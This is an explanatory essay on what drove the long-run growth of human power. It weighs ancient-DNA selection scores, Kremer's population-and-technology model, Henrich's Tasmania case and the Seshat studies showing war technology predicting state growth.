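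Neither reading measures how able people were in the past. Researchers estimated the effects from people who grew up in industrial societies, with schools, medicine and enough to eat. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom might not have helped a child herding goats. Upbringing also greatly affects test results, as the twentieth-century rise in average scores shows.

### Too small and too early

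If the high reading is correct, an average person of 10,000 years ago would have scored about 89 on a test where the modern average is 100. That would be a real change, and a small shift in the average can have a large effect at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve whose width hasn't changed, the share of people above 130 would have risen from about 0.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent, more than sevenfold. On the low reading, the share would have nearly doubled.

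The argument about institutions assumes that no slight rise in capacity carried people over some threshold. If inventions depend on a few exceptional people, a sevenfold increase in their share could be important. But the population also grew about 2,100-fold over the Holocene, assuming an illustrative starting figure of 4 million. Even on the high reading, population growth would account for about 11 of the 14 doublings in the number of people above 130.

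The timing fits the growth in power even less well. The score stopped rising about 2,000 years ago, but by Morris's estimates, energy use per head in the Western core rose more than sevenfold after 1 CE and war-making capacity rose about 2,000-fold, with almost all of this growth coming after 1800. In Iceland, the schooling score fell during the twentieth century, when power was growing faster than ever.

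Natural selection could have contributed more to the earlier growth. Energy per head in the Western core nearly tripled between 3500 BCE and 1 CE, and the score rose most steeply within those years. But the first Mesopotamian cities appeared soon after 4000 BCE, well before that. If the cities and the rise in the score are connected, cities and dense farming populations may have created the conditions that favoured these variants, rather than the other way round. Reich similarly explains Bronze Age selection in general as people descended from hunter-gatherers adapting to crowded settlements and to life with animals.

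### The case against trusting the scores

Geneticists have badly misread this kind of evidence before. Northern Europeans are on average taller than southern Europeans, and for about a decade many researchers believed that natural selection had caused the difference, because polygenic scores seemed to prove it. In 2019 two teams showed that all or nearly all of the signal was false.

The cause was population stratification, which arises when groups differ in both their genetic variants and their environments. Suppose northerners are taller only because they eat better. Any variant that is more common in the north will then be correlated with height, and in an association study it will appear to make people taller. When thousands of these small errors are added up, northerners appear to be genetically much taller. The mistake is hard to spot because northerners really are taller, just as the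 false result would predict.

Test results are more vulnerable to this than height, because they depend heavily on schooling and class. According to The Infinitesimal, a comparison of ordinary studies with family studies found that more than 60 per cent of the estimated effects for cognitive function probably reflected confounding of some kind, against about 10 per cent for height. The article also reports that another team found traces of stratification from modern European data when they applied a schooling score to ancient DNA.

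Akbari and colleagues knew this history, and Reich had helped to expose the error over height. Without correcting for ancestry, they found an enormous trend in the height score. After the correction it vanished, as it should have. Their check with East Asian data is the best answer to the critics, since it is hard to see how the same accident could have happened in both places. The family check removes the most confounding but gives the least certain result, because family studies are still small. Larger ones could resolve the uncertainty.

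Coop also points out, in *Divergence in polygenic score predictions among populations*, that a score built from living people leaves out older variants that have since disappeared. Many variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited with the true cause, and a marker that works well in one population may work badly in another.

Because of these problems, DNA can't yet show whether the two newborns in the thought experiment, one at Stellmoor and one in Hamburg, would be equally able. Reich says that, before any correction for ancestry, Europe's ancient hunter-gatherers score about 3 SD below the modern average on the predictor for intelligence tests, while the early farmers who moved into Europe score about the same as people today. The hunter-gatherers' gap is not part of the rise of 0.74 SD. It is a difference between the averages of two distant populations, which is the kind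 of comparison polygenic scores do worst. The Stellmoor band were European hunter-gatherers, but the gap can't be taken literally to mean that a child from Stellmoor would struggle in a Hamburg school.

### Why different variants need not mean different averages

The same caution applies to groups of people alive today. Even if genes affect a trait and populations differ in how common the variants are, the populations don't necessarily differ genetically in the trait, as Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*.

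A trait might be affected by four variants, each of which adds one point per copy. Suppose their frequencies are 60, 40, 60 and 40 per cent in one population, and 40, 60, 40 and 60 per cent in another. The populations differ at every variant, but the differences cancel out. People carry two copies of each stretch of DNA, so the average in both populations is 2 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 4 points.

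Kleman and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that had been separate for 1,000 generations. For a given trait, the size of the differences in variant frequency did not predict the difference in genetic averages. To establish that two populations differ in their averages, a researcher would need to show that the frequency differences mostly point the same way, using estimates free of stratification. Present methods can't do this reliably. The article in The Infinitesimal reports scores for cognitive performance in five broad population groups. The group that came first with ordinary estimates dropped to the middle with family-based ones, and changing a single technical setting reordered the groups again.

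This doesn't refute Akbari and colleagues, who looked for changes that went in the same direction in many places over time, but it does mean nobody can use their result to rank living peoples. They studied only Europe and the Near East, and similar selection may or may not have happened elsewhere.

### Farming and states on several continents

History provides some evidence about the rest of the world. Within the last 12,000 years or so, people in several regions took up farming separately, growing wheat-like cereals in the Near East, for example, and maize in the Americas. States also arose more than once. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Reich observes that these peoples had been apart for a very long time. Their ancestors had reached New Guinea by about 40,000 years ago and the Americas by about 15,000 years ago.

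Selection in Europe and the Near East could not have given people in the Americas the ability to farm or to build states. Either the same mental changes happened separately on each continent within a few thousand years, or people everywhere already had what they needed before they separated. The second explanation is much simpler, and Reich says almost everyone in his field accepts it. In 2016 he and his colleagues searched for a decisive mutation that might have spread through all humanity between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, when art and new kinds of tools became common. They found none, though they could have missed many small genetic changes.

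If the capacity was already there, people had the brains for farming tens of thousands of years before they began it. Something other than a new mental ability must then have led them to start, and Reich's colleagues point to the unusually stable climate of the Holocene. The evidence shows that people on several continents had enough mental capacity to start farming and build states. It doesn't prove that average capacity was identical everywhere or stayed fixed afterwards.

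The second step of the argument should therefore be more modest. Human brains may not have stayed the same, because natural selection was active throughout the Holocene and may have altered some mental traits in at least one large region. It is still defensible to say that brains changed little compared with the growth in human power. The argument requires that inherited capacity changed too little, and at the wrong times, to explain most of that growth.

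## Could more people and more knowledge explain the growth without institutions?

If brains changed too little to explain the growth in human power, the cause might be growing population and knowledge rather than institutions such as states, markets and laws. More people have more ideas, and ideas accumulate because others can copy them. Better techniques then feed more people, who have more ideas in turn.

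### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into a few lines of algebra. He begins with what a society produces:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so on a fixed amount of land each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer sets T at 1, which removes it from the equation. Dividing by population gives output per person:

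y = A × p^(α−1)

With the same technology, more people means less for each.

Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus. People multiply when income is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and their numbers fall when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to "a larger, but not significantly richer, population", as Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the Malthusian hypothesis. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the population that a given technology can support:

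p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

The last assumption is about ideas. Each person is equally likely to invent something however many other people there are, and a new plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers will use it than if ten will. Technology therefore improves in proportion to the number of possible inventors:

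growth rate of A = g × p

Here g stands for ideas per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1−α)

In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate doubles when the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Taken literally, this means the population becomes infinite on a particular date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to historical data and got Friday 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

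His fuller version has no such date. In it, population takes time to respond to income, so incomes rise once technology improves faster than people can multiply, and richer parents eventually have fewer children. We need this version to explain modern energy use because the simple model keeps incomes at subsistence. The simple model can explain population growth, which accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings in total energy use, but not the growth in energy use per person.

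### Where individual ability comes in

If people became cleverer, each of them would presumably have more ideas, which would raise g. Kremer keeps g constant for a million years, starting with *Homo erectus*, and growth still speeds up. So the model supports the claim that human power could grow enormously without a change in brains, but institutions have no special role in its explanation of that growth.

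Even if g, the number of ideas per person, is constant, its size can still matter. In the equation for technology, 10 per cent more ideas per person has the same effect as 10 per cent more people. Small differences in g also compound. On the figures Kremer uses for Africa, Asia and Europe together, a g 1 per cent lower would have delayed the population they reached in the year 1500 by only about 116 years. But the modelled population was growing so fast by then that it would have been 159 million in 1500 instead of 407 million. Two isolated groups with almost the same g could therefore look very unequal when they met.

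Both ability and institutions can affect g. Kremer says that ideas per person vary with economic and political institutions, but he leaves this out because he expects the variation to average out over very long periods. A could also include the effects of institutions, since it covers anything that lets the same people get more from the same land. For example, a court that settled irrigation disputes would raise A, just as a better plough would.

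### Landmasses cut off by the sea

Kremer used the flooding of land bridges around 10,000 BCE as a natural experiment. Melting ice raised sea levels, which almost ended contact between several parts of the world. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

| | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
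|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farms and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered with a wide range of tools, and Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainland Australians. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of this order was 1 in 24. On the much smaller Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

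That is impressive for such a crude model, but the odds assume that the landmasses differed only in size, when they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. A larger landmass also has room for more polities, so its people have more chances to come up with useful laws and forms of government, as well as tools, and to copy them from their neighbours. The experiment is good evidence that scale helps, but it can't show whether scale worked through tools or through institutions.

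### Did growth really speed up before industry?

Kremer also compared the growth rate of world population with its size at 37 dates. By his figures, growth averaged less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037 per cent from then until 1 CE, and 0.073 per cent from 1 to 1600.

Suppose the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power. An exponent of 0 would mean ordinary compound growth, and an exponent of 1 would match the simple model. Kremer's estimate for the period up to 1960 is 1.22. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a method that lets each random shock affect later growth, and found an exponent of 0.55 for the value of world output since 10,000 BCE. Growth speeds up with size whenever the exponent is above zero, so Roodman's estimate still implies feedback, though weaker than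 Kremer's does. One would also expect a lower exponent if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

A different explanation is that existing knowledge speeds the growth of new knowledge, however many people there are. Kremer rejects it because it doesn't fit what happened after the Second World War. For this effect alone to explain the history of population, technology would have to grow eight times as fast whenever its level doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the postwar decades, with no such acceleration.

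Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the pattern existed before industrialization. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The modern surge also dominates the result. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2 per cent a year since, the same calculation would still give a positive exponent. When Garfinkel starts in 10,000 BCE and adds one date at a time, the exponent is not clearly above zero until he reaches about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals makes it positive earlier, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

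Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. In many regions the counts show a burst of growth when intensive farming arrived, followed by long stretches of little growth or even decline. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, distrusts these counts because changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave. He adds that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are best. Neither side has good figures for the millennia that matter most. Growth was faster at the end of the Holocene than at the beginning, but nobody can yet show that rising population drove the increase throughout.

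### How a small population can lose skills

In Kremer's simple model, small populations learn slowly but never forget. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that they can also lose skills. His example is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised ones, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

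Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish had once supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat people ate, but fish bones had disappeared by about 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish.

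Henrich explains such losses by how people learn. Suppose N people all try to copy the best toolmaker among them. Most of the copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount L. The copies also vary, with a spread S, so now and then someone gets lucky and surpasses the original. The next generation copies whoever is best by then. For the distribution of copying errors that Henrich uses, known as the Gumbel distribution, average skill changes each generation by

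S × (ln N + 0.577) − L

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. A larger group will have more lucky copies, so its best toolmaker will be better. If L is five times S, as it might be for a fairly simple skill, the group needs about 83 learners to avoid losing ground. If L is eight times S, it needs about 1,670. A group that shrinks from several thousand learners to several hundred can therefore keep improving at simple skills while it loses complex ones, although nobody in it has become less intelligent. This fits Tasmania, where some stone tools improved slightly while bone tools died out.

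Some archaeologists dispute the evidence. Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the deposits long after fish bones stop. He adds that his model doesn't depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool, fish-rich coast had never learned to fish. The Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands both fished.

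A reduced need for warm clothing does not, on its own, convincingly explain why Tasmanians gave up their bone tools. Henrich thinks they had used some of these tools to make warm clothing, which they would have needed less as Tasmania warmed after the ice age. But southern Australia also became warmer, and people there still wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians tied wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin.

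Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how selectively people learn. The model assumes that everyone identifies and copies the single most skilled person. If most people learned from their parents instead, one brilliant toolmaker among thousands would do little for the rest, and population size would matter much less.

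N is the number of people who can learn from one another, not the total population. It depends partly on rules about trade, marriage, secrecy and war. A large population could still consist of many small groups that never met.

### Why farming began when it did

The link between population and technology does not explain the time before farming well. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, think feedback between population and technology roughly fits the Holocene, but they call the late Pleistocene, the last part of the ice ages, a great puzzle.

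The same three researchers had already proposed a solution to part of it. They argued that farming was hardly possible before the Holocene. Ice-age climates were drier as well as colder, and the air held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Worst of all, conditions could change sharply within a few generations. People need a long time to turn a wild grass into a dependable crop and learn to live on it, and an unstable climate would have ruined their efforts before they succeeded. If this is right, we can explain the long wait for farming without assuming that people lacked a mental ability or an institution.

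The dates when farming began support the idea that a change of climate affecting both continents led to it. People in the Near East began growing cereals around 10,000 BCE, and people in Mexico began growing maize, beans and squash within about three thousand years of that. Under Kremer's model, the Americas should have been much further behind because their population was far smaller. A shared change of climate would explain the short gap, and it may also help explain why Kremer's prediction for the Americas was too low by a factor of six.

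But anatomically modern humans were also alive during an earlier warm period, which ended about 115,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found no sign that they farmed. They may have been too few, known too little or lacked some mental ability that later people had, but we can't tell which from the climate. Climate also explains little of the growth after farming began, because the Holocene climate was already mild and fairly stable both when the first cities appeared and when Britain industrialized.

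### Growth in jumps

Robin Hanson thinks growth came in a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady pace. In *The Growth Groove Game*, he says some two million years ago the number of human-like hunter-gatherers began doubling about every 250,000 years. About ten thousand years ago, the number of farmers began doubling roughly every thousand years. Since industry became common about two hundred years ago, the world's output has doubled about every fifteen years. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and almost 70 times faster again with industry. Each change to a new mode took much less time than one doubling in the previous mode.

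Hanson lists more than twenty features that people have credited with these changes, among them brains, language, trade, law, marriage and patents. He concludes that "we just don't know" which ones mattered most, but he insists that any answer must fit the dates. Writing can't have caused farming if it came thousands of years later. Anyone who thinks writing caused the industrial revolution must explain why it had so little effect on growth for the five thousand years before.

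In his own guesses, institutions play a small part. He suggests that growth among hunter-gatherers came from new mental features that made it easier to pass on behaviour by culture. He attributes farming's growth to the crops and animals themselves, because a better seed could open up whole new territories while a better shoe helped only a little. For industry, he suggests networks of experts who shared what they knew, at first mostly about agriculture. He thinks good property rights probably helped but may not have been necessary. However, expert networks have customs about what to share and whom to believe, so on North's definition even this guess relies partly on institutions.

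Hanson's dates make it harder to credit the state with the growth. States and writing both appeared in the middle of the farming period, and in his scheme neither began a new, faster mode of growth, as farming and industry did. They may still have kept growth going, or raised energy use per head, as Morris's figures suggest.

Whether the jumps are real is still uncertain. A single accelerating curve needs fewer assumptions than three separate rates, and random shocks could make a smooth trend look like a series of jumps. However, in a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman reports that his own smooth model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one in ten chance that world output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He accepts that growth may have come in episodes, but knows of no simple theory that would produce them.

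### What is left for institutions to explain

Kremer himself doesn't think population explains differences between countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, which he attributes to the skills and social institutions that let Belgians use technology invented elsewhere. Once ideas can spread between countries, the number of inventors in a country is a poor guide to how well its people live.

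The same is true of whole regions. Kremer's appendix gives Europe 180 million people in 1800, India 190 million and China 330 million. Europe had the smallest population of the three but industrialized first. Institutions are one possible reason, but so are accessible coal, high wages and luck. The comparison rules out population as the explanation but doesn't show which of the others is right.

Population also stopped growing for long periods when Kremer's model predicts growth. The world had about 190 million people in 200 CE and the same number in 400, although Kremer's estimated rate implies growth of about a fifth. It had 360 million in 1200 and slightly fewer in 1400. Kremer attributes the later standstill to the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and another between 1600 and 1650 to the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. Plague can be explained without institutions,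 but wars and dynastic collapses are failures of the arrangements that keep peace and order. Kremer's model treats these failures only as random shocks.

The number of people and ideas also cannot explain which societies defeat others. The Mongols conquered China even though China had more people and more inventions.

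## Did states and war drive the growth of large societies?

The Mongols beat China by fighting better, and many scholars think war also explains why large states exist. Others credit the services that states provide, or the taxes that rulers learned to collect. They are all trying to explain how societies grew from independent groups of hundreds or a few thousand people early in the Holocene to states that, in some cases, now have more than a billion inhabitants.

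Farming made the growth of large societies possible but did not guarantee it. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) examined 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. They looked for the first state in each region to control at least 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of South Korea. Such a state most often appeared about two thousand years after farming did, and 23 per cent of the regions had none by 1500 CE.

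### Providers, tax collectors and conquerors

According to one group of theories, states arose because they solved problems that villagers could not solve separately. Farmers in a dry valley would all gain from a canal, but each would gain even more by letting the others dig it, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody digs. A chief who can punish shirkers can make everyone dig. The canal then feeds more people, who need more canals, and the chief needs assistants to organise the work. The historian Karl Wittfogel thought irrigation had produced the despotic states of Asia in this way. Other scholars emphasise roads, food stores or markets, where someone has to prevent theft and settle disputes.

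The political scientist James Scott gave more weight to what rulers took than to what they provided. He argued that the earliest states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. Wheat grows above ground in fixed fields, ripens at a predictable time and keeps well. An official can arrive at harvest, see how much a farmer has grown, take a share and store it to feed soldiers, who help him collect from more villages. Yams are much harder to tax because a farmer can leave them in the ground until he needs them. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) adds that taxing is easier when all the fields in a region ripen at once, because officials can take most of what they want in a single trip instead of visiting several times a year.

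The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that states began with conquest. As farming populations grew, villages fought over land. In open country such as the Amazon basin, the losers could move away and clear new fields. In the coastal valleys of Peru, desert, mountains and sea hemmed in the farmland, so the losers had to stay and pay tribute. Repeated conquests joined villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states, whose rulers needed officials to govern the defeated. In *The Origins of States*, David Schönholzer and Pieter François found that states emerged faster where the land was rich and people had few ways to leave, which fits Carneiro's argument.

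Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has a more general theory of war that does not require the losers to be trapped. When a new weapon makes war deadlier, badly organised societies become more likely to lose their independence or disappear. The survivors tend to be those with more people, a central command and specialised officials, and their neighbours must then match them or risk the same fate as the losers. Turchin (2026) stresses in *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution* that selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. For example, a man who avoids battle improves his own chances of survival, but a society full of such men is likely to lose.

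Institutions contribute to the growth of power in all these theories, but the theories differ on what started it. Wittfogel points to a shared need, Scott to a crop that rulers could seize, and Carneiro and Turchin to the threat from other societies.

### Testing the grain theory

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested Scott's theory by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. They counted a culture as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. They used the cultures' traits to estimate how often each trait had been gained or lost along the branches of the tree.

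In Opie and Atkinson's model, cultures that relied on grain became states at a low rate, 0.07 on the model's scale, while the estimated rate for cultures without grain was zero. Intensive farming, which yields the biggest surplus, looks more like a result of statehood than a cause. It raised the rate of becoming a state from 0.03 to 0.06, but being a state raised the rate of adopting intensive farming from 0.05 to 0.31. This favours Scott's view over the view that a large surplus was enough to produce states. Grain also seems to have come before taxation, although Opie and Atkinson had tax data for only 83 societies.

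Scott's claim that all early states were grain states may still be true, but it does not hold for states in general. Fourteen of the states in the sample, most of them in tropical Africa, relied mainly on other crops. Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and statehood within the African language family to which most of these states belong.

### How Seshat turns history into numbers

Turchin and colleagues compared all these theories at once, using Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists code the features of past polities. The 2022 study covers 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, from 35 areas in ten world regions. Each area is about 100 kilometres across, and each region includes at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For every century, the databank records which polity held each area. UCLA Anderson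 Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations* gives the example of the Konya Plain in Turkey, which belonged in turn to the Roman, Byzantine and Ottoman empires.

The team measured social complexity in three ways:

- scale, which combines a polity's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement;
- hierarchy, the average number of levels in its army, administration and settlements;
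- governance, the share it had of eleven features such as full-time bureaucrats, a legal code, judges and professional soldiers.

They then chose 17 measures to stand for the rival theories.

| Kind of theory | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Crop yield; years since farming became common | Supported |
| States as providers | Public works; irrigation; size of largest city; markets; money; information systems | Not supported |
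| Size itself | Population; territory | Not supported |
| Conflict within societies | Social classes; length of the chain of command; cereal crops | Not supported |
| Religion | Moralizing gods; human sacrifice | Not supported |
| War between societies | Range of military technology; iron and cavalry | Supported |

Large states and advanced weapons tend to occur together, but we can't tell from this alone which caused which. The team therefore used lagged regressions, which predict a society's complexity in one century from conditions in the century before, always including its complexity at that time. If having cavalry in 800 BCE helps predict a society's size in 700 BCE, even after allowing for its size in 800 BCE, then cavalry preceded growth. This kind of test, which the economist Clive Granger made well known, gives better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, but it can still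 mislead if a third factor drives both.

Each of the 17 measures can be included in the equation or left out, which gives 131,072 possible combinations. The team compared them using a standard score that improves with accurate predictions and worsens with extra terms. A model that scores more than 10 points worse than the best has almost no support. The best models combining farming with the services states provide scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best models combining farming with war.

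### How large were the effects?

The best equation for scale was:

scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means a society ten times as large. A society with a scale of 6 has about a million people. The last term counts 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for one of them and 2 for both. The effects over one century are therefore:

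- acquiring both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 points, which makes a society about 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise have been;
- an extra tonne of crops per hectare adds 0.10 points, or about 26 per cent;
- an extra thousand years of farming adds 0.02 points, or about 5 per cent.

These gains build up over several centuries but eventually level off, because the negative squared term slows growth as societies get larger. Iron and cavalry had the clearest effect in the study. For each of the three measures of complexity, chance would produce an effect as strong less than once in a million tries. The broader range of military technology helped predict hierarchy and governance, but had no clear effect on scale once the equation included iron and cavalry.

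The full models account for about 90 per cent of the variation in complexity, partly because they include past complexity and most societies resemble what they were a century earlier. Without past complexity, the models account for between 58 and 71 per cent.

Turchin and colleagues found that the grain measure did not predict further growth after allowing for yields and war. This is compatible with the findings of Opie and Atkinson, who asked whether grain came before statehood. Grain could have helped the first states to form without making later ones any bigger. Turchin and colleagues also think that public works, money and religion may have helped to hold large societies together even if these did not start the growth.

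### What happened when horses and guns arrived

The largest states expanded in the third millennium BCE, when bronze weapons were spreading, and stopped growing for much of the second. Growth resumed after about 1000 BCE, as iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of more than a million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The delay after iron varied much more, so cavalry is the better predictor of when these empires appeared.

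Europeans later brought new weapons to other parts of the world. Spanish horses spread to the Great Plains of North America, and by the eighteenth century the Comanches dominated the southern plains and were raiding deep into Mexico. Hawaii had four or more chiefdoms when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards one of their rulers, Kamehameha I, obtained Western arms and conquered the rest. But Kamehameha already ruled a chiefdom, so the guns added to the power of an existing institution.

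The Americas before Columbus are a harder case. The Aztecs had good weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute this to transport, because Aztec armies had to move their supplies on foot, whereas the Incas, who built the only very large empire in the Americas, had llamas to carry loads. Scheidel (2026), who is otherwise sympathetic to Turchin's project, is not convinced in *Toward a New Universal History?* that llamas explain much about so large and diverse an empire. His objection is serious. The Incas had neither cavalry nor iron, so something else must have let them rule on that scale.

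### Where did the weapons come from?

Institutions might still have come first if powerful states had produced the best weapons. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rise of the war machines*, using the same databank and much the same method. They scored each society on 46 items, including types of weapon, armour, fortification and transport animal, and looked for what predicted the score a century later.

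Apart from the existing level of technology, the best predictors of military technology were iron and cavalry, world population, and the technology of societies with related languages. Being near the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, also helped, and crop yield had a weaker and less reliable effect. The size of a society and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect, which surprised the team. Arabia, for instance, had only small polities in the early centuries CE, but it adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, as trade tied it more closely to the Roman and Persian empires.

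Stateless steppe herders invented mounted warfare, and the largest states came later, which complicates the claim that institutions made humans powerful. On this evidence, growing populations and wider contacts improved weapons, and better weapons then favoured larger and better organised states. Institutions still help explain the growth of human power, but as a result of these earlier changes as well as a cause of later ones. The effect of world population also fits Kremer's view that more people produce more inventions.

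However, the 46 items record only whether a society used a technology, not how much of it the society could muster. A tribe with a thousand horsemen scores the same for cavalry as an empire with a hundred thousand. According to Morris, Qin was able to raise its huge army mainly because it was better organized, so institutions may have mattered most for the size of armies.

World population and trade may also have depended on institutions. Rome and Persia supported the trade that connected Arabia to the rest of Eurasia, even if Arabian governments had little to do with it. World population is also the same for every society in the data in any given century, so another worldwide trend that rose over the same period might have predicted weapons equally well.

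The 2022 study explains why states became larger and more complex, but does not show whether such states captured more energy per person. The only result that bears on this is that societies with more specialised governments tended to have higher crop yields a century later. The effect was fairly weak, but it is direct evidence that institutions increased people's control over nature as well as over each other.

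### Can anyone code ten thousand years of history?

Many historians doubt that such comparisons mean anything, because every society has its own history. Turchin replies that unique societies can still have features in common. Scheidel agrees and complains that most historians ignore this kind of work.

A more practical objection is that much of the evidence is missing. The team had hoped to measure the severity of war directly, with 17 indicators, but found so little data that they used military technology instead. The two measures were closely correlated, at over 0.9, but the team could compare them only in well-documented polities. They also counted a weapon as absent unless they had evidence that people used it. A society that left few traces may therefore look both simple and poorly armed, which would exaggerate the link between weapons and complexity. The result for iron and cavalry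 is less vulnerable because it relies on separate maps of how the two spread.

For other gaps, the team used multiple imputation: they filled each gap many times with different plausible values and repeated the analysis to see how much the results varied. This gives a more realistic margin of error, but it can't supply the missing facts.

Societies are not independent cases. Italy and France both inherited technology from Rome, so counting them as two separate successes overstates the evidence. To account for this, Turchin and colleagues added terms for distance and related languages to their equations. Opie and Atkinson used a language tree for the same reason, but a language tree misses borrowing between neighbours who speak unrelated languages. To test whether recent borrowing had misled them, they repeated the analysis assuming that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had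 none of the traits, and the pattern remained.

Coding also requires judgement. Seshat does not count an official as a full-time bureaucrat if he is also a priest or a soldier, but another historian might. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* notes that defining states by bureaucracy has caused disputes over how to classify ancient and medieval polities. The 2022 study avoids some of these disputes by scoring polities on three scales without deciding which were states. Seshat also records uncertainty and disagreement among experts. *The two types of society* reanalysed Seshat's complexity data with a different statistical method and got largely the same results.

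That reanalysis could not detect errors in the Seshat databank itself, and few other studies could either. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, six of which used Seshat.

Iron and cavalry also spread across Eurasia at about the same time, so Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects, and something else that spread with them might be the real cause. They call their findings tentative. The link between cavalry and later empires is probably real, because it recurs in several parts of Eurasia with a similar delay. The case against the other theories is weaker, because some of the measures are crude. For example, the presence of a market is little guide to how much people traded there.

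### Domination and collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, thinks "civilization" is too flattering a word for early states. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) calls them "Goliaths", collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. His first example is Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi. Maize farming arrived there around 900 CE, and by 1100 the city had 10,000 to 15,000 people. One mound contains 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. People began to leave a few decades after the city's peak. Its population halved within fifty years, and little more than a century later the whole area was empty.

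Cahokia fits both Carneiro's theory and Kemp's, since people who could leave eventually did. But large societies were not all equally oppressive. A 2026 study of 31 premodern societies found that population size alone did not explain how far elites concentrated power, and that the source of the rulers' income mattered more (Independent Media Institute, *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy*, 2026). Some rulers relied on broad taxes on their own people, and others on income from sources that a few people could monopolise, such as mines or long-distance trade. Turchin's theory also allows that competition between societies could produce oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improved people's lives.

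Kemp argues that Goliaths create the conditions for their own destruction. By his count, states have lasted 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres only 155. But Turchin's theory also predicts that many states will be short-lived, because rivals keep eliminating the weaker ones. The figures therefore don't prove that domination destroyed these states. Kemp himself points out that most states ended without a wider collapse of society.

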